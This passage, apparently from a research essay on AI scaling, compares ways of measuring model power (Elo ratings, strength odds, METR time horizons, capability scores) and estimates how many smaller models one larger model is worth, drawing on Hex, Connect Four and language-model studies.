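*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) separates efficiency from existing abilities, treating the first as a flow and the second as a stock. It measures efficiency in bits of useful structure gained per joule of energy. A model that has stopped learning has a current efficiency of zero, even though it can still do everything it learned in training. A measure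 of learning alone would therefore miss most of what such a model can do for its users.

Legg and Hutter opposed including computing resources in the definition of intelligence. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Chollet counted experience and prior knowledge rather than brain size, so this objection does not directly apply to him. Their own measure, universal intelligence, also gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly from data.

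### Comparing machines with people

Other researchers base their scale on human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely tested psychological model of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27 percent overall and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

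The total doesn't show how uneven the abilities are. GPT-5 earned the full 10 points on two of the ten abilities and none on another. Adding the scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, but a person who completely lacks an essential kind of thinking can't always compensate with other strengths. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give both models a zero. The scale also stops at 100 percent, so it can't measure how power grows beyond the level of an educated adult.

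According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a strength of this approach is that psychologists fixed the list of abilities in advance, so a developer can't quietly narrow it to suit a favoured system. But the definition leaves open whether a system has to act on its own or only answer when prompted, and a system with a wide range of abilities may still fail in unfamiliar conditions. Legg and Hutter had earlier objected to human tests because a computer could be a bundle of special programs for typical intelligence-test questions and be next to useless at anything else.

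Zhou and colleagues scored each ability separately and tied each score to the difficulty of the questions. They wrote guides for rating questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply them to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Each rating runs from 0 to "5 or above". A model's ability on one kind of demand is the rating at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions where no other demand is rated higher.

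Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, answered 62 percent of about 3,800 natural-science questions correctly and had an estimated ability of 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of each of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy below 40 percent but leave its estimated ability at 4.3. Unlike the scores of Ho and colleagues, this estimate also doesn't depend on which other models take the test.

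The levels are logarithmic by design. Zhou and colleagues noticed that roughly one person in 10 could answer a knowledge question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4, and they applied the same rule of thumb to the other dimensions. An ability of 4.3 therefore corresponds to questions that about one person in 2,000 could answer. They based the rule on education statistics, not on testing a large population.

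They also describe their levels as a ratio scale on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. This is harder to defend than the equal spacing, because the ratio depends on where zero lies. By the rule of thumb, one person in 100,000 can answer a question at level 6 and one in 100 at level 3, so the powers of ten are 5 and 2 and their ratio is 2.5. In another version of the rule, a question is at level 3 if a group of 1,000 people nearly always includes someone who can answer it, and at level 6 if it takes a group of a million. The powers are then 6 and 3, which still differ by 3 but have a ratio of 2.

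Among the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, knowledge abilities depended mostly on size, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic, mathematics and questions about what other people think. In each of two families, the largest model's gain over the second largest was "marginal". This is weak evidence against a logarithm because the increases in size were small, from 90 to 405 billion parameters in the Llama family and from 14 to 32 billion in a set of reasoning models released by DeepSeek. However, the growth in raw accuracy did slow among the Llama models. Accuracy rose from 46 percent at 11 billion parameters to 65 percent at 90 billion and 68 percent at 405 billion, or by about 20 points per tenfold increase in size on the first step and 6 on the second.

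### Is one number enough?

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether human intelligence is one ability or several. Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. Louis Thurstone instead proposed seven primary abilities. As Legg and Hutter explain, many psychologists now combine the two views in a hierarchy, with *g* at the top and more specialised abilities below it.

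The evidence for AI models is similarly mixed. According to Zhou and colleagues, a 2023 analysis of language models by Burnell and colleagues found three underlying factors, resembling reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while a 2024 analysis by Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the results differ mainly because the two teams studied different sets of models.

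How well a single number summarizes models' abilities could depend heavily on which models a study includes. If models differ only in training compute, those with more will tend to be better at everything, and a single factor will explain nearly all the differences. Once developers vary size and reasoning methods separately, one model can be better at reasoning while another has more knowledge. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters got 75 percent of all the questions right and Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, got 68 percent, although the largest models generally had the highest knowledge abilities. A single score hides this trade-off because it depends on how many questions test each ability.

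Ho and colleagues' single capability score accounted for about 81 percent of the variation between models on the most widely used benchmarks. If "variation" means variance, as it usually does, the typical error in predicting a model's result is 44 percent as large as it would be without the score (the square root of 1 − 0.81 is about 0.44). On a benchmark where results typically differ from the average by 20 points, the prediction would typically miss by about 9. That is accurate enough to follow AI's general progress, but a hospital choosing between two similar models should test them on its own work.

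### Capability and influence

None of these scores measures how much a system can change the world, which is what "power" often means. A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked what distinguished optimisation power from wealth, since rich people can also bring about outcomes that would be very unlikely by chance. Someone who buys a phone obtains a very improbable arrangement of matter without being able to design one. Another reader replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence. But if we count bits in the final outcome, we credit the buyer with the engineers' work.

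Universal intelligence avoids this problem by placing every agent in the same environments with the same possible actions. It therefore measures capability, but influence also depends on a system's resources and access. Suppose one company runs a single copy of a model with no internet connection, and another runs 1,000 copies of the same model at ten times the speed, with access to email and a bank account. Both have the same capability score, but the second company gets 10,000 times as much model work per hour, and its copies can send messages and spend money.

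How much capability matters also depends on the task. Another reader of the post pointed out that intelligence can't change the odds in fair roulette, but helps a little in blackjack and a great deal in chess. In arguing against the loss-of-control scenario, Barak and Edelman assume that much of the world is closer to roulette, too unpredictable for elaborate plans to help. If they are right, influence could grow more slowly than any capability score. But it could grow much faster if access and the number of copies grow along with capability. A plot of test scores against the logarithm of N can't show which will happen.

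### What a useful unit has to do

A useful unit of power should let us add amounts together, as we do with lengths, or exchange them for something else, as we do with money. Capability scores fail this test, because two models that each score 1.60 do not make a team that scores 3.20. The unit should also be stable, so that a model's result doesn't change whenever the tester adds harder questions. Finally, differences in the number should matter to someone. A rise in accuracy from 98 to 99 percent halves the errors, which could be very valuable in a pharmacy but worth nothing to someone who wants a few ideas for a poem.

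| Measure | Can we add or trade it? | Is it stable when tasks change? | Do differences matter to someone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Only as a count of right answers | No | Yes, if the questions resemble real work |
| Capability score | No | Partly, because it adjusts for difficulty | Only once someone links it to results |
| Universal intelligence | Yes, its weights set the exchange rate between environments | Yes, once the reference machine is fixed | Unclear, because simple environments dominate |
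| Optimisation power | Yes, bits add across independent problems | No, it depends on the default outcomes | Yes, to whoever holds the preferences |
| Learning efficiency | Yes, skill against experience | Only within the chosen range of tasks | Yes, where data is scarce |
| Separate ability levels | No | Largely | Yes, for predicting success on a given task |

No measure in the table clearly passes all three tests. Chess ratings and the length of task a model can complete are easier to interpret, because they refer to games won and hours of human work. The number of smaller models that a larger one replaces does better on the first test, because a buyer can compare the price of one large model with the price of many small ones. Money and working time fully pass that test, because people already add and trade them.

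## Does the logarithm survive a change of unit?

Researchers can report results for games and timed tasks in more than one unit, and the choice of unit changes the shape of the curve. In several board games, a program's rating rises with the logarithm of its compute, while its odds of winning rise as a power of its compute. Language models' capability scores and the length of the tasks they can complete differ in a similar way.

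### Ratings and odds

Chess players and game programs often have Elo ratings, in which only the gap between two ratings matters. A player rated r₁ can expect the following score against a player rated r₂, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points means 100 to 1.

The Bradley–Terry model describes the same games with a positive number for each player, called strength and written γ. The odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. We can picture each player holding γ lottery tickets, with a single draw deciding the game. The two systems make identical predictions if

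Elo = 400 × log₁₀ γ

Neumann and Gros (2022) pointed out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that if Elo rating grows with the logarithm of compute, strength grows as a power law. If the rating rises by c points with each tenfold increase in compute, strength grows as compute to the power c/400.

The best measurements come from AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself, using a search through possible moves to improve on its first guesses. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, applied it to Hex, where two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A larger board makes the game harder. Jones trained about 200 networks of different widths and depths on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved 2,800 versions of them during training. Each version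 played 1,024 games against every other version trained on the same board size.

For each amount of training compute, Jones took the best rating any network reached. On every board, this rating started flat at the level of random play, then rose steadily by about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, then levelled off at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, but a single slope fitted all the boards.

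The fitted slope was 510 points, so strength grew as compute to the power 1.3. A program with twice its opponent's training compute was therefore about 2.4 times as strong and had an expected score of 71 percent. Jones rounded this to two thirds and noticed that a player with twice the compute wins exactly that often in a much simpler game, where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Jones suggested that a Hex program might likewise have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, but said the match could be a coincidence. The random-number game resembles the random search for delivery routes. Optimisation power in that search, measured in bits, grew with the logarithm of the number of tries, whereas the odds of winning the game grow in direct proportion to the number of draws.

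Neumann and Gros varied the number of parameters directly. They trained 1,326 agents on Connect Four and 714 on Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. When training was long enough for size to be the main limit, strength grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. When they chose the best network size for each compute budget, strength grew as compute to the power 0.55 in both games. An agent with twice its opponent's parameters could expect to score about 65 percent, and one with twice the compute about 59 percent.

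These experiments come close to a direct test of Barak's original claim, because the type of network and the training method stayed the same while N changed. An agent's power grew with the logarithm of N when measured in Elo, but almost in proportion to N when measured in strength. The table shows the result for compute in three units.

| Training compute | Elo gain | Strength | Expected score against the first agent |
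|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 220 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 100 | 440 | 12.6 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 660 | 45 | 98% |

The Elo column follows a logarithm, the strength column a power law, and the last column a sigmoid. All three describe the same games, so playing more games between these agents could not show which is right.

The largest Connect Four agents came within 10 Elo points of a perfect player, after which adding parameters could not improve them. In a third game, Oware, the exponents were lower, at 0.75 for parameters and 0.37 for compute, but the largest agents played worse than smaller ones, and others were still improving when training ended. Neumann and Gros could not explain why the compute exponent in Hex was more than twice theirs, though they noted that Jones had varied the depth of the networks as well as their width. Elo also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually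 beats C, then A usually beats C, so it would be useless for a game like rock-paper-scissors.

Loss would have been a poor guide to the Connect Four agents' playing strength. Neumann and Gros tested the agents on positions labelled by a perfect solver and found that the error in predicting the winner hardly changed with network size, even though ratings rose by hundreds of points.

### What a logarithm means to an economist

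In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared the ratings of chess and Go programs with the computing power the programs used while playing, which is different from training compute. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess programs from 1957 to 2019, and 246 more in Go programs since 1990. Computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings and 49 percent in Go. Programmers also improved their methods during these years, so the estimated gains from computing power probably include some that came from better software.

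Thompson and colleagues concluded that computing needs exponential increases in input to produce linear gains in output, and contrasted this with the power laws that economists usually assume. For the two games, the contrast comes from the unit. A slope of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power means that strength follows an ordinary power law with an exponent of 0.6, and so has diminishing returns. Deep Blue's designers had planned on 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, which means strength growing exactly as the square root of speed.

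They also fitted a power law to the Elo ratings themselves and found an exponent of only 0.05. The exponent means little, because Elo has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would lower the exponent but would not change the predicted result of any game.

We can't explain away every logarithm this way. In the same study, the error in three-day temperature forecasts in the United States fell by a third of a degree Fahrenheit with each tenfold increase in computing power. An error in degrees has a true zero, so the shape of this curve is a fact about the world. But the data are barely enough to determine that shape, because a logarithm and a power law with a small exponent fit the forecasts about equally well. Starting from an error of 5 degrees, both give about 3 degrees after a millionfold increase in computing power. After a second millionfold increase, the logarithm gives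 1.0 degree and the power law 1.9. Unlike the power law, the logarithm eventually gives an error below zero, so it must fail at some point.

### The length of a task

Most of what people want from a language model doesn't involve playing against an opponent. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long skilled people take to do each task in a set, mostly in software, and has the model attempt them. It then fits an S-curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. This length is the time a person would need, and the model may take much more or less time.

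*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so that figure is best taken as a lower bound.

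The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In the January table, the doubling time since the start of 2024 was 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at 80 percent success. Like the yearly rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, these trends reflect both better methods and more compute.

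### Why fewer errors mean longer tasks

A simple calculation shows how the horizon can grow quickly while accuracy barely moves. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, considered a task with many steps, each of which the model gets right with probability p. If one mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Setting this equal to the required success rate s and solving for n gives the horizon, H, in steps:

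H = ln s / ln p

If the error rate per step is ε, then p = 1 − ε, and ln p is close to −ε when ε is small. The horizon for a success rate of one half is then about 0.69/ε, so it is inversely proportional to the error rate.

| Accuracy per step | Error per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 6,931 |

The last column grows tenfold with every row, even though the first column alone would suggest that progress is stopping. If the error per step falls as compute to the power −a, the horizon rises as compute to the power a, which is not logarithmic growth. This is one reply to Toby Ord's pessimistic reading of the scaling laws, since even small gains in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible.

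The derivation assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, whatever has happened before, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Neither assumption holds in general. A model that caught and fixed half its errors would have a horizon twice as long as the formula predicts from its raw error rate. If mistakes led to further mistakes, the horizon would be shorter.

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The five largest of the seven models were nearly perfect on the first step. But the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.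 If its errors were independent, it would have had to get about one step in 22 wrong from the start.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors this history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history was perfect, presumably because the text had become long. Larger models kept going for more turns but were no less prone to making errors after earlier mistakes. The researchers didn't try to fit a scaling law to the gains from size, because they had at most four sizes from any one family.

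Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps with reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. Such a large difference between two versions of the same model makes it hard to treat the horizon as a function of size alone.

We can also check the formula against METR's own results. If the error rate is constant, the horizon at 50 percent success should be 3.1 times the horizon at 80 percent, because ln 0.5 is 3.1 times ln 0.8. METR reports a ratio of about 5, so success declines more gradually with task length than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, so a model fails at some short ones and succeeds at some long ones. The inverse relationship between errors and task length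 is a useful approximation, but we shouldn't expect exact exponents from it.

### From a capability score to working time

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, observed that the horizon and training compute both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025. They combined this with a model in which spending on compute also drives the discovery of better algorithms, and derived that the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of compute, which makes the horizon a power of compute. They describe their experimental support for the theory as limited.

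Much depends on the assumption about algorithms, because any two quantities that grow at constant rates will fit a power law, whether or not one causes the other. If compute grows about fourfold a year and the horizon doubles every seven months, the exponent is about 0.85. If the horizon doubles every four months, it is 1.5. Both exponents include the contribution of better methods. The theory implies that a slowdown in compute would slow progress as a whole. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, Whitfill and colleagues found that models would reach a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability seven years later than they would if the trend continued.

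The benchmark data of Ho and colleagues offer a way to estimate the effect of compute with methods held fixed. Their capability score, C, which puts models with different benchmark results on one scale, rose with the logarithm of compute within each of three families of Meta's models. They also compared C with METR's horizons and found

horizon in minutes ≈ exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

They fitted this relationship to about 60 percent of the models in METR's data and kept the rest for checking. C accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. The formula gives a horizon of 3.8 minutes of working time for GPT-4 and about 180 minutes for GPT-5, so a gap of 1.05 units on the capability scale corresponds to a horizon 48 times as long.

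We can now put the two relationships together. On average, C rises by 0.168 for each unit of ln F, so C = 0.168 ln F + b, where b depends on the training method. Substituting this into the formula gives

horizon ≈ exp(3.69 × 0.168 × ln F + constant) = another constant × F^0.62

Growth is no longer logarithmic when capability is measured as a time horizon. If a family of models' capability grows with the logarithm of compute, its time horizon grows as a power of compute, somewhat faster than a square root. The table shows how the result depends on which model family is used to estimate the slope.

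| Family | Slope of C per unit of ln F | Exponent for the horizon | Horizon with 10 × compute | Compute needed to double the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.66 | × 4.6 | × 2.8 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.74 | × 5.5 | × 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.44 | × 2.8 | × 4.8 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.62 | × 4.2 | × 3.1 |

The exponent for parameters is also 0.62 if D stays fixed, but it doubles to 1.24 if D grows in proportion to N. By this estimate, a compute-optimal model with twice the parameters could complete tasks more than twice as long, even though its capability score would still rise with the logarithm of N.

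The result of the calculation does not depend on the arbitrary scale of C. If we doubled every capability score, the slope against compute would double, the factor of 3.69 would halve, and the exponent would still be 0.62. The result relates arithmetic operations to human working time, both of which have a true zero.

But the exponent combines two separate fits, so I wouldn't rely much on its exact value. The link between C and the horizon comes from models by several developers over several years, which differ in training methods and in how much they reason before answering. The link between C and compute comes from twelve Meta models. A gain in C from extra compute may not lengthen the horizon as much as an equal gain from better methods. The range from 0.44 to 0.74 covers only the differences between the three families, so the true uncertainty is wider.

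Another way of estimating the exponent gives a much lower figure. Suppose the error per step falls in proportion to the loss above its floor, as the earlier argument about scoring rules suggests for long answers. With the corrected loss equation, halving that excess loss takes about 49 times more compute. The horizon would then grow as compute to the power 0.18, far below the bottom of the range. The gap could mean that average loss is a poor proxy for the mistakes that matter in a task, which we have other reasons to believe, or that the joined estimate is too high. Both methods give a power law, but doubling the horizon takes 3 times the compute under the joined estimate and 49 times under this one.

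### Do cheap models catch up?

The choice of unit also affects forecasts about who will have the most capable AI. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer that spends a fixed amount on training each year with one that keeps increasing its spending. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms make both developers' effective compute grow exponentially, but it grows faster for the one with the growing budget. Whether the fixed-budget developer eventually catches up depends on how we measure performance.

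If the measure has a ceiling, the gap between the two developers always closes eventually, because both approach the ceiling and the richer one just gets there first. Benchmark accuracy has a ceiling, and so does a chess program's score against human opponents. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a far larger computer would score little better against humans.

If the measure has no ceiling, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than log log F, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Suppose the two developers start with compute F₀ and multiply it each year by a and b, with b larger than a. After t years, the logarithms of their compute are ln F₀ + t ln a and ln F₀ + t ln b. The difference between these logarithms keeps growing, but their ratio approaches ln b/ln a. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a difference, so the gap approaches a constant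 if performance grows as log log F and closes if it grows more slowly. The proof assumes regular growth, which excludes curves that keep alternating between long plateaus and sudden climbs.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the effect with an example in which, each year, hardware becomes 1.36 times more cost-effective, algorithms become 2.8 times more efficient, and the richer developer triples its spending. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3.8 a year for the poorer developer and 11.4 for the richer one. These rates give the following results in the four cases.

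| Growth of the measure | Example | The richer developer's lead in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches a ceiling | Benchmark accuracy | Disappears |
| log log F | A boundary case | Settles at 0.6 |
| log F | Elo below perfect play, capability score | Grows by the same amount each year |
| F^0.62 | Time horizon | Grows faster every year |

Logarithmic growth is therefore much too fast for cheap models to catch up. Taken literally, Barak's rule implies that a developer that keeps raising its spending will have an ever-larger lead in power over one that doesn't. If the horizon grows as F^0.62, tripling the spending each year would roughly double the ratio between the two developers' horizons each year.

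The same trend can show the gap between leading and cheaper models shrinking in success rate and growing in hours. Fogelson and colleagues projected METR's seven-month doubling forward and assumed that cheaper models follow the same path at 55 percent of the speed. With their constants, the best models in late 2026 would succeed at 83 percent of one-hour tasks and the cheaper ones at 49 percent. By 2033 both would succeed at more than 97 percent, with a gap of under 3 percentage points. That year, however, the leading models would have a horizon of about 14,000 hours and the cheaper ones 67 hours. The team calls these stylised estimates rather than forecasts, and they are already too low. The projected horizon for late 2026 is about six hours, but METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview earlier that year.

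The gap that matters depends on what people want from the model. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so this engineer gains little by paying for a better model once cheap ones are nearly always right. The other wants to hand over the longest project possible and will keep finding uses for a leading model.

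The distinction also matters for policy. If a model becomes dangerous once it can reliably help someone copy a known attack, then restricting a rival's access to chips only delays the danger, because cheap models will eventually cross the same threshold. If the danger comes from an ability that keeps growing with compute, the restriction could preserve a lasting lead. Even if the two sides' scores on a measure eventually converge, the gap can widen for years first, and those years may matter more than the eventual convergence.

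Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how compute grows and how knowledge spreads. Revenue may not support exponential growth in spending, and the gap in compute could then shrink. They show that their classification still holds if compute grows as a power of time, but much slower growth could change it. They also assume that all developers share the same improvements in hardware and algorithms. If leading companies keep their best methods secret, cheaper models will take longer to catch up, and if shared progress stopped altogether, they might never catch up.

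Their framework also leaves out rewards that depend only on rank. Suppose a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest on a test. Even if the two developers' scores converge to within a hundredth of a point, the richer one will still win the whole contract.

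## How many small models is one large model worth?

Barak's critic proposed measuring power by effective population, which avoids the choice between Elo points and odds, or between scores and hours. Its exchange rate, k, is the number of models with N parameters needed to replace one model with 2N parameters. The critic guessed that k tends to exceed 4, and so expected 250 million models working together on science to get more done than a billion models half their size.

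To find k, we only have to decide when two groups have done equally well. If a judge marks each group's work and someone then squares all the marks or takes their logarithms, groups that tied before still tie, so k stays the same. The drawback is that k shows how many small models a large one is worth but doesn't show how much either produces.

### When is the larger model the better buy?

One reply in the thread pointed out that k = 4 is the break-even point on compute. Doubling both N and D quadruples training compute, so by this measure the larger model is worth training only if k is above 4.

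That would be right if every copy needed its own training, as every human scientist does. But a developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, so doubling its size only doubles that cost. At 20 training tokens per parameter, it takes 120N² operations to train the smaller model and 480N² to train the larger one. Let W be the number of tokens that all the copies of the larger model write. If k times as many small copies write k times as many tokens, the two options cost the same when

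120N² + 2N × kW = 480N² + 4N × W

which gives

k = 2 + 180N/W

The table applies this to models with 70 and 140 billion parameters, assuming that each copy writes 50 tokens a second for a year.

| Copies of the larger model | Running cost relative to its training cost | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 82 |
| 1,000 | 19% | 10 |
| 4,000 | 75% | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 190% | 2.8 |
| 1 million | 19,000% | 2.0 |

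With few copies, training uses most of the compute, so a developer does better to train the small model and run more copies of it unless k is very high. With many copies, training uses a negligible share of the compute, and the break-even value of k falls to 2. The critic's 250 million copies are far beyond the last row of the table. If k were exactly 4 at that scale, the larger models would do the same work with half the compute.

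Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a reason to expect real developers to be somewhere in the middle. Suppose ten times more training compute lets a model do the same work with a tenth of the running compute. A developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for running could then use 10 for each, cutting the total from 101 to 20. The total is lowest when the two amounts are equal, which puts the break-even k at 3.5. If ten times more training compute instead cut running compute by a factor of 100, the total would be lowest with two thirds of the compute going to training, and the break-even k would be 5. The reply's figure of 4 is therefore reasonable for a developer that minimizes total compute, although the argument behind it leaves out running compute.

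### How does k depend on teamwork?

The exchange rate depends on how well copies combine their work as well as on how good each copy is. Suppose n copies of a model with N parameters produce n^s × g(N), where g(N) is the output of a single copy. If s is 1, twice as many copies produce twice as much, as when each copy answers its own customers. If s is 1/2, it takes four times as many copies to produce twice as much, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. Setting the two groups' outputs equal gives

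n^s × g(2N) = (kn)^s × g(N)

and therefore

k = (g(2N)/g(N))^(1/s)

| Effect of doubling size on one copy's output | k if s = 1 | k if s = 1/2 | k if s = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| × 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| × 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

Poor teamwork raises k, because many small models are then a worse substitute for a few large ones. It also changes how fast power grows with model size for a given k. If k is 4, doubling the size of every model quadruples the group's output when s is 1, but only doubles it when s is 1/2, the critic's guess for human researchers.

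If output instead grows as g(N) × (1 + κ ln n), where κ is a constant, no single k exists. Chen, Hui and colleagues found a pattern of this kind inside a network in *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025). They had one model process several versions of the same input in parallel, each with its own learned prefix, and a small extra network combined the predictions into one. They trained models with 0.5 to 4.4 billion parameters on up to eight versions. Using n versions reduced the loss about as much as multiplying the number of parameters by 1 + κ ln n, with κ at 0.39 for code and 0.33 for general text.

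By this formula, eight streams were worth about 1.8 times the parameters on code and 1.7 times on general text, so they did not match a model twice as large. If the formula holds beyond eight streams, matching the larger model on code would take 13. Matching ten streams of the larger model would take about 1,300 streams of the smaller one, so k would rise from 13 to 130 small-model streams per large-model stream. The method is still useful on devices with little memory. For a 1.6-billion-parameter model, going to eight streams required 22 times less additional memory than getting the same improvement by adding parameters.

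Chen and colleagues also derived why extra streams help so little. If the streams' errors have correlation ρ, averaging n of them divides the loss above the floor by

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent errors, eight streams would divide this excess loss by 8. With a correlation of 0.5, eight streams would divide it by 1.8, and no number of streams could divide it by more than 2. In the corrected loss equation, doubling N divides the size penalty by about 1.27, so if the correlation were above 0.79, no number of streams could match a single doubling. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so high correlations are plausible.

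k can be constant even when the score rises with the logarithm of n. If the score equals a × log N + b × log n, the two logarithms trade off at a fixed rate and k is 2^(a/b). Logarithmic growth rules out a constant k only when a larger model also multiplies the benefit of each extra copy.

### Trading training for running time

Experiments with the board game Hex provide some of the cleanest measurements of how much extra computation a weaker player needs to match a stronger one. Jones let programs on the 9 × 9 board look at between 1 and 512 positions before each move. A program with ten times more training compute could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the compute during play, down to the minimum of a single position. Jones had expected compute during play to be much more effective than training compute. Jones later attributed the result to search having to improve the choice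 in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them.

An analysis of AI's economic returns by Epoch AI offers a way to convert such results into k. It assumes that output is proportional to running compute × F^c, so that tenfold more training compute replaces 10^c times as much running compute. Doubling N at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters multiplies F by 4 and each copy's running cost by 2, so

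k = 2 × 4^c

Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty, which implies a k of about 8. The Hex result implies a k of about 10. The conversion assumes that the copies work on separate problems. If a small model needs ten times as many steps per problem, a developer needs ten times as many copies to solve the same problems in the same time.

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated the Hex analysis and found that the rate changes with skill. Weak programs needed about 40 times more compute during play to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute, while strong ones needed only about 5 times more. Near perfect play, programs could not improve further without more search, even with a larger network. Villalobos and Atkinson expected language models to need 10 to 100 times more compute when running to make up for the same cut,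 on most tasks that don't require specific facts or very particular skills such as rhyming.

Newer evidence comes from models that reason at length before answering. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares the best scores of models in different ranges of training compute. To get 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations used 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ used 1.6 million. That is a ratio of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though the paper gives 1.4. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the gap was about tenfold.

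The table converts these results into exchange rates, assuming that doubling N quadruples the training compute. The last two rows are measured in tokens instead of operations, so they don't need the extra factor of 2 in the formula.

| Source | Task | Increase needed after a tenfold cut in training | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | × 15 in compute | 10 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Hex, weak play | × 40 in compute | 18 |
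| Villalobos and Atkinson | Hex, strong play | × 5 in compute | 5 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Most language tasks | × 10 to 100 in compute | 8 to 32 |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Science questions | × 14 in tokens | 5 |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Long documents | × 10 in tokens | 4 |

Most of these values support the critic's guess, but I'd treat them as rough. Developers can also raise training compute by using more text with the same N, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of size. The last two rows compare models from different developers, whose methods may also differ.

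The rates also apply only over a limited range, beyond which a weaker model can't make up the difference by working longer. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens. Villalobos and Atkinson did not expect known techniques to extend the trade beyond three or four orders of magnitude.

The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on the task. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger model used nine times more training compute. It scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more per token, possibly because the tasks were easy enough for extra reasoning to help.

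### When someone can check the answers

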